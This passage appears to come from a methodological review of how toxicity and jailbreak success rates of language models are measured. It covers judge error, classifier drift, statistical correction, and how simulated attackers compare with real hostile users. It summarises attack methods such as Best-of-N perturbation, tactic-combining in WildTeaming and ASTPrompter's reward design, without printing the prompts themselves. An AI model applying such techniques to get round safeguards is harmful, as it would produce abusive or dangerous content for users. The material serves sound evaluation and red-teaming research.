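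Judges were much less likely to distort large differences. All eight ranked the attack on the model's internals above GCG by at least 58 points. The narrow comparison between models depended on the choice of judge and on the threshold for success, which few readers would notice. One judge rated replies from 1 to 5. The same ratings gave a success rate of 4.6% when a 3 or higher counted as a success, and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

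The spread between judges can be far wider. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies that three people had each labelled. The set came from HarmBench, and the majority labels imply that about 45% of the replies were harmful. Recall is another name for the TPR, and precision is the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. Together with the true rate, they determine the measured rate:

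$$m=a\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

A developer could therefore report a success rate of 3% or 53% for the same replies. The two Qwen models were usually right when they flagged a reply, but they rarely flagged one, so their high precision gives little reassurance.

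The three chat models in the table are small, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so better prompts might raise their recall considerably. The HarmBench classifier also had an advantage, since its developers built this dataset to validate it. The results show the risk of using small judge models that nobody has checked, but they are weak evidence of how a large 2026 model would perform.

### Errors that depend on the prompting strategy

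Automated judges can distort the comparison when their errors differ between prompting strategies. This can happen because a strategy changes the form of the reply as well as its content, and form affects judges' verdicts. A poor judge can still rank strategies correctly if it makes the same errors on all of them.

Gao tested this by adding harmless text around replies that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part untouched. A refusal sentence at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the chat models' verdicts. Presenting the reply as dialogue from a thriller reversed between 41% and 60%. Neither change reversed more than 2% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts. Two people reread 80 of the replies with reversed verdicts. After Gao settled five disagreements, all 80 still counted as harmful. The highest reversal rates are imprecise because they come from Qwen2.5 3B,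 which had correctly flagged only 16 replies.

These reversals could easily affect a comparison between fictional framing and formal rewording. Suppose both strategies have a true rate of 20%. Phi-3.5-mini detects about 65% of ordinary harmful replies, but the thriller frame reversed 41% of its correct verdicts, which would reduce detection to about 38%. With a false positive rate of about 13% for both strategies, the measured rates would be 23% for formal rewording and 18% for fiction, and the tester would wrongly conclude that fiction was less dangerous.

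Automated judges can also mark harmless replies as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which replies with made-up content triggered false positives, and they suggest that attacks that use gibberish strings may produce more such replies. They also describe a judge that counted replies containing only an end-of-text marker as harmful, and cite a report that two different judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one, an error that was rare on other models.

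#### The best attack that became the worst

The more attempts a strategy makes, the more chances a judge has to raise a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) examined plain requests and four attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One attack, Best-of-N, randomly changes the letters of a request and tries up to 10,000 times. In one comparison, it had the highest attack success rate, but it had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct.

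The reversal is good evidence that false positives can decide a ranking, but the exact order is less certain. Multiplying by precision assumes that each successful request rests on a single flagged reply. At 22% precision, one flagged reply has a 22% chance of being harmful, but ten independent ones have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful reply. An attack that draws many flagged replies per request may therefore deserve a higher corrected rate. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

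The paper's main claim, that judges perform only slightly better than a coin toss, rests on a sample without the plain refusals that most judges classify correctly. To save labour, people labelled only replies that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers then tested four other judges on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this set. A judge that always agreed with StrongREJECT would call them all harmful and score exactly 50%, however accurate it was on ordinary replies.

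The claim therefore applies only to contested replies. They still matter because they decide the result when an attack needs only one flagged reply in 10,000 to succeed. The labels cannot show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed, so the corrected rates account only for false positives.

Some of the paper's figures also conflict. It gives the number of labelled replies as both 6,642 and 6,442, but its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It reports 1,437 harmful replies as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but these percentages are reversed. The paper also notes that higher harm ratings were rarer, so the counts are probably right and only about 22% of the flagged replies were harmful. The judges' average accuracy before the researchers selected easier requests is given as both 57% and 53%. These errors don't change the main finding, but a reader who accepted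 the 78% would think StrongREJECT was far more precise than it was.

#### When the errors roughly cancel

Checking a judge separately for each condition can also support a comparison. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared four versions of an attack on models that accept images. One person labelled 250 replies, with extra examples near the judge's cutoff, where mistakes are most likely. The judge agreed with the person on 80% of the replies. Replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones would have raised one version's success rate by 7.2 points and lowered another's by 3.4, without changing any main ranking.

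So a judge with modest accuracy was good enough for the large differences in that study. But those two shifts would change the gap between the versions by almost 11 points, enough to reverse the 5-point difference in the 200-request example.

### Perspective API as a changing judge

Toxicity classifiers also have true and false positive rates, measured against human readers' judgments. Jigsaw retrained Perspective API without giving researchers version numbers, so two studies that both name it as their scorer may have used different versions.

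Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The text had not changed since 2020, but the number of prompts scored as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Of the 25,000 full sentences originally in the top quarter of the scale, only about 5,000 remained there.

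Rescoring also changed model rankings. Stanford's HELM leaderboard then covered 37 models and had been running for about six months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved replies, the toxic rate changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved to a new rank. The models' toxic rates were so close together that a fall from 10.7% to 9.0% moved OpenAI's text-curie-001 from 35th place to 23rd (first is the least toxic).

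Retraining the judge did not lower every score by the same proportion, so the order of old results could change. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of several methods for making models less toxic, UDDIA came out worse relative to the others than before, and DAPT came out better. Comparing a new score with a competitor's old score copied from a paper can therefore favour either side.

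*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. It also lists several problems that affect the results in earlier sections.

Hartmann and colleagues dispute the common reading that a toxicity score of 0.7 means seven in ten people would call the text toxic. Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike almost any real collection of text, so the usual 0.5 threshold is a convention. Moving it can change both the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

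The service also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. That is fewer than 100 English words, so abuse late in a long reply would have gone unscored, which lowers the scores of strategies that build up to it slowly. The limit may also help explain why GPT-4's insults seemed milder when Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked for 500 words. Their check, which repeated a short insult 25 times, could not have revealed the limit because the insult also filled the opening characters.

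Language also affects the scores. Hartmann and colleagues cite findings that German text scores higher than comparable text in other languages, which supports the suspicion that GPT-4 was no ruder in German than in English. They also cite a score of 0.10 for an abusive Hindi word and 0.97 for the same insult in English, so a low toxic rate in Hindi could reflect a low TPR. Within English, the service flagged African-American English and harmless mentions of gay people too often, and it missed implicit hatred. A strategy that produces politely worded hatred would therefore look safer than one that produces swearing.

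#### After the closure

Perspective API shuts down at the end of December 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering direct help with moving to another tool. Until then, a researcher with saved replies from two studies can score them all on the same day, which removes the effect of retraining. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rescore old replies, check published scores, or add a new model on the same scale.

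If the judge changes, researchers can still compare strategies within one study as long as they kept the replies, because the new judge can score both strategies. The change mainly harms comparisons with older papers that published only their rates. A toxic rate from 2021 and one from 2027 will differ because of the strategy, the target model and the judge, and no one can tell how much of the difference comes from the judge.

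Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets to preserve a fixed reference. Developers can run a new classifier on these texts and see where its scores differ. The release contains record numbers instead of the texts, so users have to retrieve the original datasets, and some posts may have disappeared. A classifier that agrees with Perspective API on these texts may still disagree with it on chatbot replies, which can be longer and more carefully worded than typical online comments.

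The available replacements also have weaknesses. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective API's 18. According to its documentation, it treats profanity as toxic whatever the intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI may change the model without changing its name, so the versioning problem could recur. Testers can download Llama Guard and ShieldGemma and keep one version permanently. However, both take their definition of harm from a written policy, so testers who write different policies will again have different judges.

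### Correcting a rate, and what it costs

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, solving the formula for *a* recovers the true rate:

$$a=\frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form, with the assumption that the TPR is greater than the FPR. For the two equally safe systems at the start of this section, the estimates are (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, which both equal 0.5.

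People have to label a sample of replies so that the tester can estimate TPR and FPR. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the correction still works if toxic replies are more common in the labelled sample than in the main test, as long as the judge's TPR and FPR are the same in both.

Multiplying by precision, as Gao and Schwinn and colleagues do, lacks this advantage. The HarmBench classifier's precision was 83.5% in Gao's sample, where nearly half the replies were harmful. With the same TPR and FPR but a true rate of 5%, its precision would be about 24%. When a judge misses many harmful replies, a precision correction also lowers a rate that is already too low. It would slightly reduce Qwen2.5 7B's 8% rate, although the true rate was 45%.

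#### How many labels?

Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. In one example, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, they estimate that an interval under 10 points wide needs about 200 labels. Their formula, however, gives a width of about 13 points for 200 labels split evenly between the two kinds of reply, and suggests that closer to 400 are needed. The example is also favourable because the corrected rate is zero, so the interval can extend only upwards.

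Comparing two low rates takes more labelled replies. Suppose the true rates are 6% and 11%, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% for both strategies, and people have labelled 200 harmless replies per strategy. Uncertainty in the two FPRs alone gives the corrected difference a margin of error of about ±4.6 points, almost as large as the 5-point difference. If people instead labelled 200 random replies per strategy and the tester used only those labels, the margin would be about ±5.4 points.

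Lee and colleagues calculate when a judge is worth using, given a fixed number of human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge. If the judge is 90% accurate on both toxic and harmless replies, the corrected rate is more precise than human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy, the range is about 6% to 94%. Many toxic rates are below 6%, so a judge has to be very accurate to reduce the human labelling needed. None of the seven judges they tested on one set of human preferences was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier set.

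#### Separate labels for each strategy

Estimating TPR and FPR once and reusing them for every strategy can widen a false gap. With the two equally safe systems, applying the second system's error rates to both would give corrected rates of 0.27 and 0.50. The false gap would grow from 14 points to 23, because the correction divides it by TPR − FPR, which is less than 1.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case in which sharing error rates reversed the result of a comparison between two models' accuracy on exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A correction that applied one model's error rates to both gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. The same arithmetic applies to judging toxic replies. Fiedler recommends estimating TPR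 − FPR separately for each model before deciding whether to share anything, which uses up much of the labour that sharing was meant to save.

An alternative called PPI++ worked better with weak judges in Fiedler's simulations. It starts with the toxic rate in a human-labelled sample from the strategy being tested. It then adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's rate on the full test and the judge's rate on that sample. The method uses the fraction that gives the most precise estimate, so a nearly useless judge has little influence. It needs a separate human-labelled sample for every strategy.

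A measured rate of zero cannot be corrected when the judge's TPR is unknown. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes this point about a judge for AI agents that handle transactions, which caught roughly a fifth of the known types of failure. If a judge catches 20% of toxic replies and the true rate is 5%, it will flag about 1% of replies, and a test of 100 replies will produce no flags more than a third of the time. Distinguishing such a result from real safety requires human labels.

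#### Cheaper precautions

Several useful steps take little effort. Wan and colleagues recommend that researchers state their criterion for harm, the judge's version and instructions, and the cutoff, and that they consider reporting results under more than one judge. If the ranking changes with the judge, the comparison is fragile. Agreement among judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish the replies and the date they were scored, and advise leaderboard maintainers to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model.

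Human labeling can also cause harm and produce errors. Pozzobon and colleagues warn that reading highly toxic text can cause lasting psychological harm. In Gao's check of 80 replies, an opening refusal twice misled one of the human readers, as it had misled the judges. A correction brings the measured rate closer to what the human labelers would have decided, so the results should also report their disagreements.

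In the earlier example, each of the 200 requests got one reply under each of the two strategies, and the judge flagged 34 of the 400 replies. Two people could read those 34 in an afternoon and find the false positives. Finding toxic replies that the judge missed would mean reading some of the other 366, and a small sample may contain none if they are rare. In a test this small, it may be simplest for people to label all 400 replies without knowing which strategy produced them.

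## How closely do simulated adversaries resemble real ones?

Even if the judge labels every output correctly, the simulated rate of toxic outputs depends on prompts that real users might never send. Simulated and real attackers can differ in their goals, wording, persistence and skill, and in how often they use each strategy.

The mix of strategies is a property of a whole population, so no single conversation, however convincing, can show whether a simulation gets it right. A tester can instead sort messages into categories *c* and compare the share of simulated and real messages in each:

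$$D=\frac{1}{2}\sum_c \left|w_{\text{sim}}(c)-w_{\text{real}}(c)\right|$$

Suppose half of the simulated messages use role-play and half ask directly, while only a tenth of real hostile messages use role-play. *D* is then 0.4, so 40% of the simulated messages would have to change category to match the real ones. The same calculation works for goals.

### How common are hostile prompts, and what are they for?

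Most public evidence on real hostile users comes from a few collections of chat logs. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected about a million conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds another million from websites where visitors could try various chatbots. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five commercial chatbots had shared through public links up to October 2025.

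The table gives the share of user messages that two automated classifiers flagged.

| Collection | OpenAI Moderation | Detoxify |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 6.05% | 8.12% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M (small random sample) | 3.08% | not reported |
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 4.1% |

The classifiers often disagreed. Both flagged only 3.73% of WildChat's user turns. The Detoxify figures also use a very low threshold of 0.1.

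None of these collections is a random sample of chatbot users. WildChat required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted anonymity. ShareChat contains only conversations that people chose to make public, and they probably share fewer of their abusive ones. Its lower figures are therefore weak evidence that users have become less hostile.

In WildChat, OpenAI Moderation labelled 88.51% of the flagged messages as sexual, so only about 0.7% of all user messages were flagged only for other reasons. A simulated attacker who seeks only hate and insults therefore covers a small part of what these classifiers detect.

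The classifiers also miss many toxic messages. In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) labelled 10,166 opening messages that people sent to Vicuna, an open chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. They classed 7.10% as toxic, including the 1.75% that were jailbreaks. To save work, they assumed that messages with very low Perspective API scores were harmless. Among the test messages that people had labelled, OpenAI Moderation caught only 11.7% of the toxic ones, and its flags, including mistaken ones, numbered about one for every seven toxic messages. OpenAI has changed the service since, but the shares in the table could still be substantial underestimates.

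*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) reports a higher rate of about 5%, or 110,229 successful and unsuccessful jailbreaks in 2.2 million conversations. But it counts a conversation as a jailbreak whenever the user's side passes a toxicity threshold, which includes insults aimed at the chatbot and misses politely worded tricks. The 1.75% in ToxicChat is a better estimate of deliberate trickery, although it covers only one website over two weeks.

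### The wording of real hostile prompts

Social media users tend to state their views directly, whereas chatbot users ask questions and give instructions. Lin and colleagues found that this difference makes hostile intent harder to detect in chatbot messages. Perspective API, at a threshold of 0.7, detected only 2.7% of the toxic messages in their test.

They also trained the same small classifier on several datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The results below use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

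| Training data | F1 | Share of jailbreaks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's online comments | 28.4% | 4.7% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 47.7% | 37.7% |
| ToxicChat | 72.1% | 83.5% |

The ToxicChat version had an advantage because its training and test messages came from the same website and were labelled by the same people. Even so, the gap suggests that online comments and web sentences are poor models of how hostile users write to a chatbot.

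In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) make a related criticism of RealToxicityPrompts, that people don't normally use chatbots to complete half-sentences from the web. Their alternative, TET, contains 2,546 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. They first kept 6,571 opening prompts whose original replies a hate-speech classifier had flagged. They then sent these to five open models, scored the new replies with Perspective API, and kept the 1,000 prompts that ranked highest for each of six kinds of toxicity, with some overlap.

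The comparison prompts were built from ToxiGen, a collection of sentences that GPT-3 wrote about minority groups, and were chosen to have roughly the same spread of toxicity as the prompts in TET. The table gives average toxicity scores for the replies, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Target model | TET prompts | ToxiGen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 24.4 | 5.3 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 23.0 | 11.8 |
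| Orca 2 7B | 41.8 | 8.3 |
| Zephyr 7B | 53.9 | 18.5 |

Luong and colleagues conclude that TET is much better than ToxiGen at exposing toxicity. This is true of these two sets, but it doesn't show that real prompts are more dangerous than synthetic ones, because the sets were selected differently. The researchers chose TET prompts that had already drawn toxic replies, but chose the ToxiGen prompts without looking at the replies. They even used Llama 2, Orca 2 and Zephyr to help select the TET prompts. A fairer comparison would select both sets in the same way.

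The two sets also have different goals. ChatGPT's profanity score was 22.5 on TET and 1.9 on ToxiGen, a much wider gap than for identity attacks (8.5 and 3.2). Llama 2's identity attack score was slightly higher on ToxiGen than on TET, as one might expect, since ToxiGen's prompts are all about minority groups.

### Borrowed skill and uneven strategies

Many real attackers copy their attacks instead of inventing them. Zhao and colleagues searched WildChat for seven well-known jailbreak prompts that had circulated online and found 9,845 copies. At most 1,297 users, about 0.6% of the total, sent them, an average of at least seven copies each. For one prompt, 211 users sent 3,903 copies.

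The prompt with the most users, 531, had the lowest success rate, with 16% of its replies flagged as toxic, compared with 38% to 71% for the other six. It was a general-purpose jailbreak, and a harmless question asked through it would produce a harmless reply, which counts as a failure here. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that people kept using an attack that didn't work.

Copied prompts can still be elaborate. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in 16,854 adversarial prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It found 105,438 uses of tactics and grouped them into 5,688 types, such as adding a disclaimer, disguising harm as humour and blaming the model for not complying. The real prompts averaged 6.3 tactics each, compared with 4.6 for PAIR, 4.7 for TAP and 1.8 for a sample from HH-RLHF, a safety-training dataset.

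These averages don't describe a typical hostile user, because the researchers kept only flagged exchanges whose prompts also drew a harmful reply from a lightly safety-trained model. This filter removed many failed attempts. The count of distinct types is also hard to compare with PAIR's 162, because the PAIR sample had only 400 prompts.

WildTeaming then gives a language model several of the collected tactics and asks it to combine them in a new attack. Against GPT-4, these attacks succeeded on 79.9% of HarmBench requests, about the same as PAIR's 78.6%. WildTeaming's successful attacks were more varied, however. When the test required between one and five distinct successful attacks within 30 tries, it averaged 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%. Tactics taken from real users therefore helped to find more weaknesses, but the new combinations may be ones that no user has tried.

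Creo and colleagues argue that real jailbreaks are no more sophisticated than ordinary conversation. They found almost no difference between the two on measures such as vocabulary, readability and predictability. The clearest difference was in length, but a randomly chosen successful jailbreak would be longer than a normal conversation only about 60% of the time. However, their definition of a jailbreak includes both carefully built attacks and plain rudeness, which would hide much of the difference if the carefully built attacks are a minority. The result is better evidence about toxic messages in general than about the skill of people who try to defeat safeguards.

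Data on the mix of strategies is scarcer. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) found role-play or fiction in 51.0% of adversarial conversations from a human red-teaming contest. But contestants want to win, so they may choose different strategies from people outside a contest.

The mix of prompting strategies matters because some produce toxic replies far more often than others. *Do Anything Now* (2023) grouped jailbreak prompts from online forums into families and found that more than 22% of replies were toxic for one family and 0.01% for another. If half the prompts came from each of these two families, about 11% of replies would be toxic, but if only 1% came from the more toxic family, the rate would be about 0.2%.

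The mix of prompts can also change which model looks safer. ChatGPT had a lower average toxicity score than Orca 2 on TET as a whole, but on 97 prompts that shared one jailbreak template, ChatGPT scored 58.3 and Orca 2 scored 25.8. Those prompts make up about 4% of TET. If they made up more than about 37%, and each model's average scores on them and on the other prompts stayed the same, ChatGPT would have the higher overall average.

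These collections provide little evidence about persistence. TET and ToxicChat use only the opening message, and WildTeaming takes its prompts from single-turn conversations. A user who starts politely and becomes abusive by the fifth message would be missing from all three.

### Rewarding prompts for being likely

Another approach is to penalise an automated attacker for writing improbable text. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, borrowed the idea from tests of aircraft and self-driving cars, which search for failures that could plausibly occur. Their attacker continues a non-toxic Reddit conversation with a message *x*, and the target model adds a reply *r*. The attacker's reward is

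$$R=\alpha\,\text{tox}(r)+\zeta\,\text{tox}(x,r)+\gamma\,\frac{\log p_M(x\mid h)}{|x|}$$

Here *h* is the conversation so far, |*x*| is the length of the message in tokens, and *p<sub>M</sub>* is the probability that the target model would write *x* next. The first two terms reward toxicity in the reply and in the whole exchange, while the third rewards predictable text. During training, the attacker writes two alternative messages at each step and learns to prefer the one with the higher reward. Training also includes some examples from RealToxicityPrompts, because toxic replies are otherwise too rare to learn from quickly.

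The table gives the rate of toxic replies, with the average log perplexity of the attacker's messages in brackets (lower means more predictable). The untrained and trained attackers are copies of the model they attack.

| Target model | Untrained attacker | ASTPrompter | Human-written attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2.7% (3.08) | 33.3% (3.10) | 4.3% (4.45) |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.9% (3.46) | 26.0% (1.24) | 7.6% (4.21) |
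| TinyLlama | 2.9% (2.57) | 88.8% (2.09) | 8.1% (5.73) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% (3.17) | 8.0% (2.80) | 9.0% (4.90) |

Training greatly raised the toxic rate on the three weaker models while keeping the text about as predictable as before, or more so. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trained attacker did slightly worse than the human-written attacks. An attacker trained on GPT-2 reached a toxic rate of 45.4% against Llama, but its messages were no more predictable than the human-written ones.

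Making the simulated attacks more realistic lowered the rate of toxic outputs. When Hardy and colleagues removed the reward for likely text, the toxic rate on GPT-2 rose from 33.3% to 74.9%, and log perplexity, which is higher for less likely text, rose from 3.10 to 3.97. All of these results come from single training runs against models without chat training.

A low perplexity doesn't mean that a message resembles what a person would send, since the human-written attacks were less predictable than ASTPrompter's messages on all four models. The score measures how probable a message is under the target model as the continuation of a Reddit thread. Chatbot users, however, make requests, misspell words and paste in long blocks of text. A jailbreak to which a language model assigns a very low probability can still be common if hundreds of people copy it.

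The score also does not account for what the user wants or whether they would try again. Hardy and colleagues mainly wanted to find toxic exchanges that a model might drift into while continuing ordinary text. Predictability is a sensible criterion for that purpose, but it does not estimate *w*(*x*), the share of users' messages that consist of a given prompt *x*.

### Comparing simulated users with people

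The most direct comparisons come from outside toxicity testing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models, all playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and wrote far fewer short messages. The simulated customers also made fewer accusations when something went wrong. The AI agent serving the customers completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

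Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in everyday chatbot use in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*. They gave seven simulators the same tasks as real users in about 1,000 conversations. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while ordinary models told to act as users wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also gave more praise. UserLM, a model trained on real user messages, came closest to people in most respects. Its mix of intentions differed from that of real users by 9.9% on the measure *D* above, compared with 14.7% to 29.6% for the other simulators.

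UserLM had an advantage in that test because some of the conversations came from WildChat, which it was trained on. In the customer-service study, it scored well below the best general-purpose models for overall resemblance to people. More detailed instructions don't reliably make simulators more realistic either. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on their own findings, the simulator's overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 in a small trial.

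*SimulatorArena* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that simulated users can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when testing AI assistants. Both findings can be true, since a simulator might rank assistants correctly without behaving much like a person. But findings about ordinary users are only weak evidence about hostile ones. Liu and colleagues took their WildChat conversations from a subset that excludes toxic ones, and Zhou and colleagues' participants were playing customers, not trying to provoke abuse.

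Studies of simulated social media users do measure hostility, though not towards chatbots. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models to imitate real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. On all three sites, the toxicity score was among the most useful clues for telling the imitations from the originals.

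Simulations can be too mild or too hostile. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), comments by models with assigned personas scored about 0.07 lower for toxicity than human comments, and showing the models more of the human discussion narrowed the gap only slightly. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues gave models past posts by the X users they were imitating. With these posts, the models followed each user's politics more closely but exaggerated that user's hostility.

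A single simulation can overstate toxicity in some posts and understate it in others. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated forum with real data from Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Simulated opening posts had an average toxicity score of 0.116, nearly four times the real figure of 0.031, while simulated comments averaged 0.161, compared with about 0.2 for real ones. A simulated attacker with the same fault would open too aggressively and then respond too mildly.

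Safety training may explain some of the mildness, but removing it doesn't make the simulations accurate. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) used uncensored models and still failed to reproduce how toxicity was distributed across political groups. Because the errors vary this much, no single correction factor could convert a simulated toxic rate into a real one.

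### Must a worst-case test be realistic?

In a test meant to find the worst case, a high toxic rate matters even if no ordinary user writes like the attacker that produced it. Such a test is used to find out whether any prompt within the attacker's reach can make the model abusive, so one success is informative even if nobody has sent that prompt before. Deng and colleagues don't claim that their attacker personas imitate real people.

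The toxic rate in a simulated attack depends on the mix of prompts tested, so it doesn't measure how often real hostile users would get toxic replies. Suppose a model gives toxic replies to 1% of direct requests, 10% of role-play prompts and 40% of machine-optimised prompts. A test with equal numbers of each would report a toxic rate of 17%. If real hostile users sent 90% direct requests, 9% role-play prompts and 1% machine-optimised prompts, the rate would be 2.2%. This adjustment still assumes that the test's role-play prompts work about as well as the ones people write.

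The real proportions can also change in response to what works. WildChat's users copied jailbreaks that other people had posted online, so a prompt that only a researcher would think of today could become common soon after someone publishes it.

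## Do test rates predict the rate of toxic outputs after release?

To predict how often a deployed model will give toxic replies to real users, a developer has to weight test results by how often users send each kind of prompt.

### Weighting each strategy by its share of traffic

The weighted sum used earlier for an attacker's individual prompts also works for groups of messages, with one group for ordinary use and one for each prompting strategy. If group *s* makes up a share *w<sub>s</sub>* of all messages and has a toxic rate of replies *t<sub>s</sub>*, the deployed rate is

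$$r=\sum_s w_s\,t_s$$

The figures in this example are invented.

| Kind of message | Share of traffic | Toxic rate of replies | Contribution to the deployed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 99.5% | 0.01% | 0.010% |
| Simple attacks | 0.45% | 2% | 0.009% |
| Skilled attacks | 0.05% | 40% | 0.020% |
| **All traffic** | 100% | | **0.039%** |

Skilled attackers send one message in 2,000 but receive about half of the toxic outputs. If their share of messages doubles to 0.1% and ordinary use falls by the same amount, the rate of toxic outputs after release rises to about 0.059% with no change to the model. The toxic output rate in a red-teaming test of skilled attacks would be 40% in both cases.

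A model can also improve in red teaming while its deployed rate stays the same. Suppose a new version halves the toxic rate under skilled attacks to 20% but doubles the rate in ordinary use to 0.02%. The deployed rate is still about 0.039%.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer with access to past conversations doesn't need to estimate each share separately, because a random sample of them contains ordinary and hostile messages in their real proportions. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Its method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

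1. The developer samples user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, the developer keeps the conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes the judge's instructions, and measures how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
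5. After release, the same judge scores real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the results with the forecasts.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 11 kinds of unacceptable content and 9 other kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the results of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking labelled only the last reply in each conversation, so even the "real" rates come from an automated judge.

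The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the production results, although they revised them after the model's release. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

The main rival method was Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI builds from real prompts that earlier models handled badly. Like a red-teaming collection, it over-represents failures by design. The tests were available for nine of the 20 categories. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still reports them and warns that their error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

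### Predicting the direction of change

A developer may first want to know whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. In the nine categories that deployment simulation and Challenging Prompts share, when the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases and Challenging Prompts in 54%. Across all 20 categories, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 84% of changes that large.

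The 92% and 54% represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed any of its extremism tests, so the tests predicted no change, which counted as a miss. Without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10. An exact McNemar test on all 13 cases gives a p-value of about 0.06, assuming that repeated results for the same category are independent.

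Developers also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across changes of every size, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.29, so chance could easily explain that difference.

### Results for hate and harassment

Two of OpenAI's categories, harassment and hate, are close to what most tests define as toxic output. Harassment covers abusive, hostile or threatening content aimed at a person or group, and hate covers abusive, demeaning or violent content aimed at protected classes. After GPT-5.4's release, the judge labeled 63.4 replies per 100,000 as harassment and 39.0 as hate. Together that is about 0.10% of replies, or less if some replies were labeled as both.

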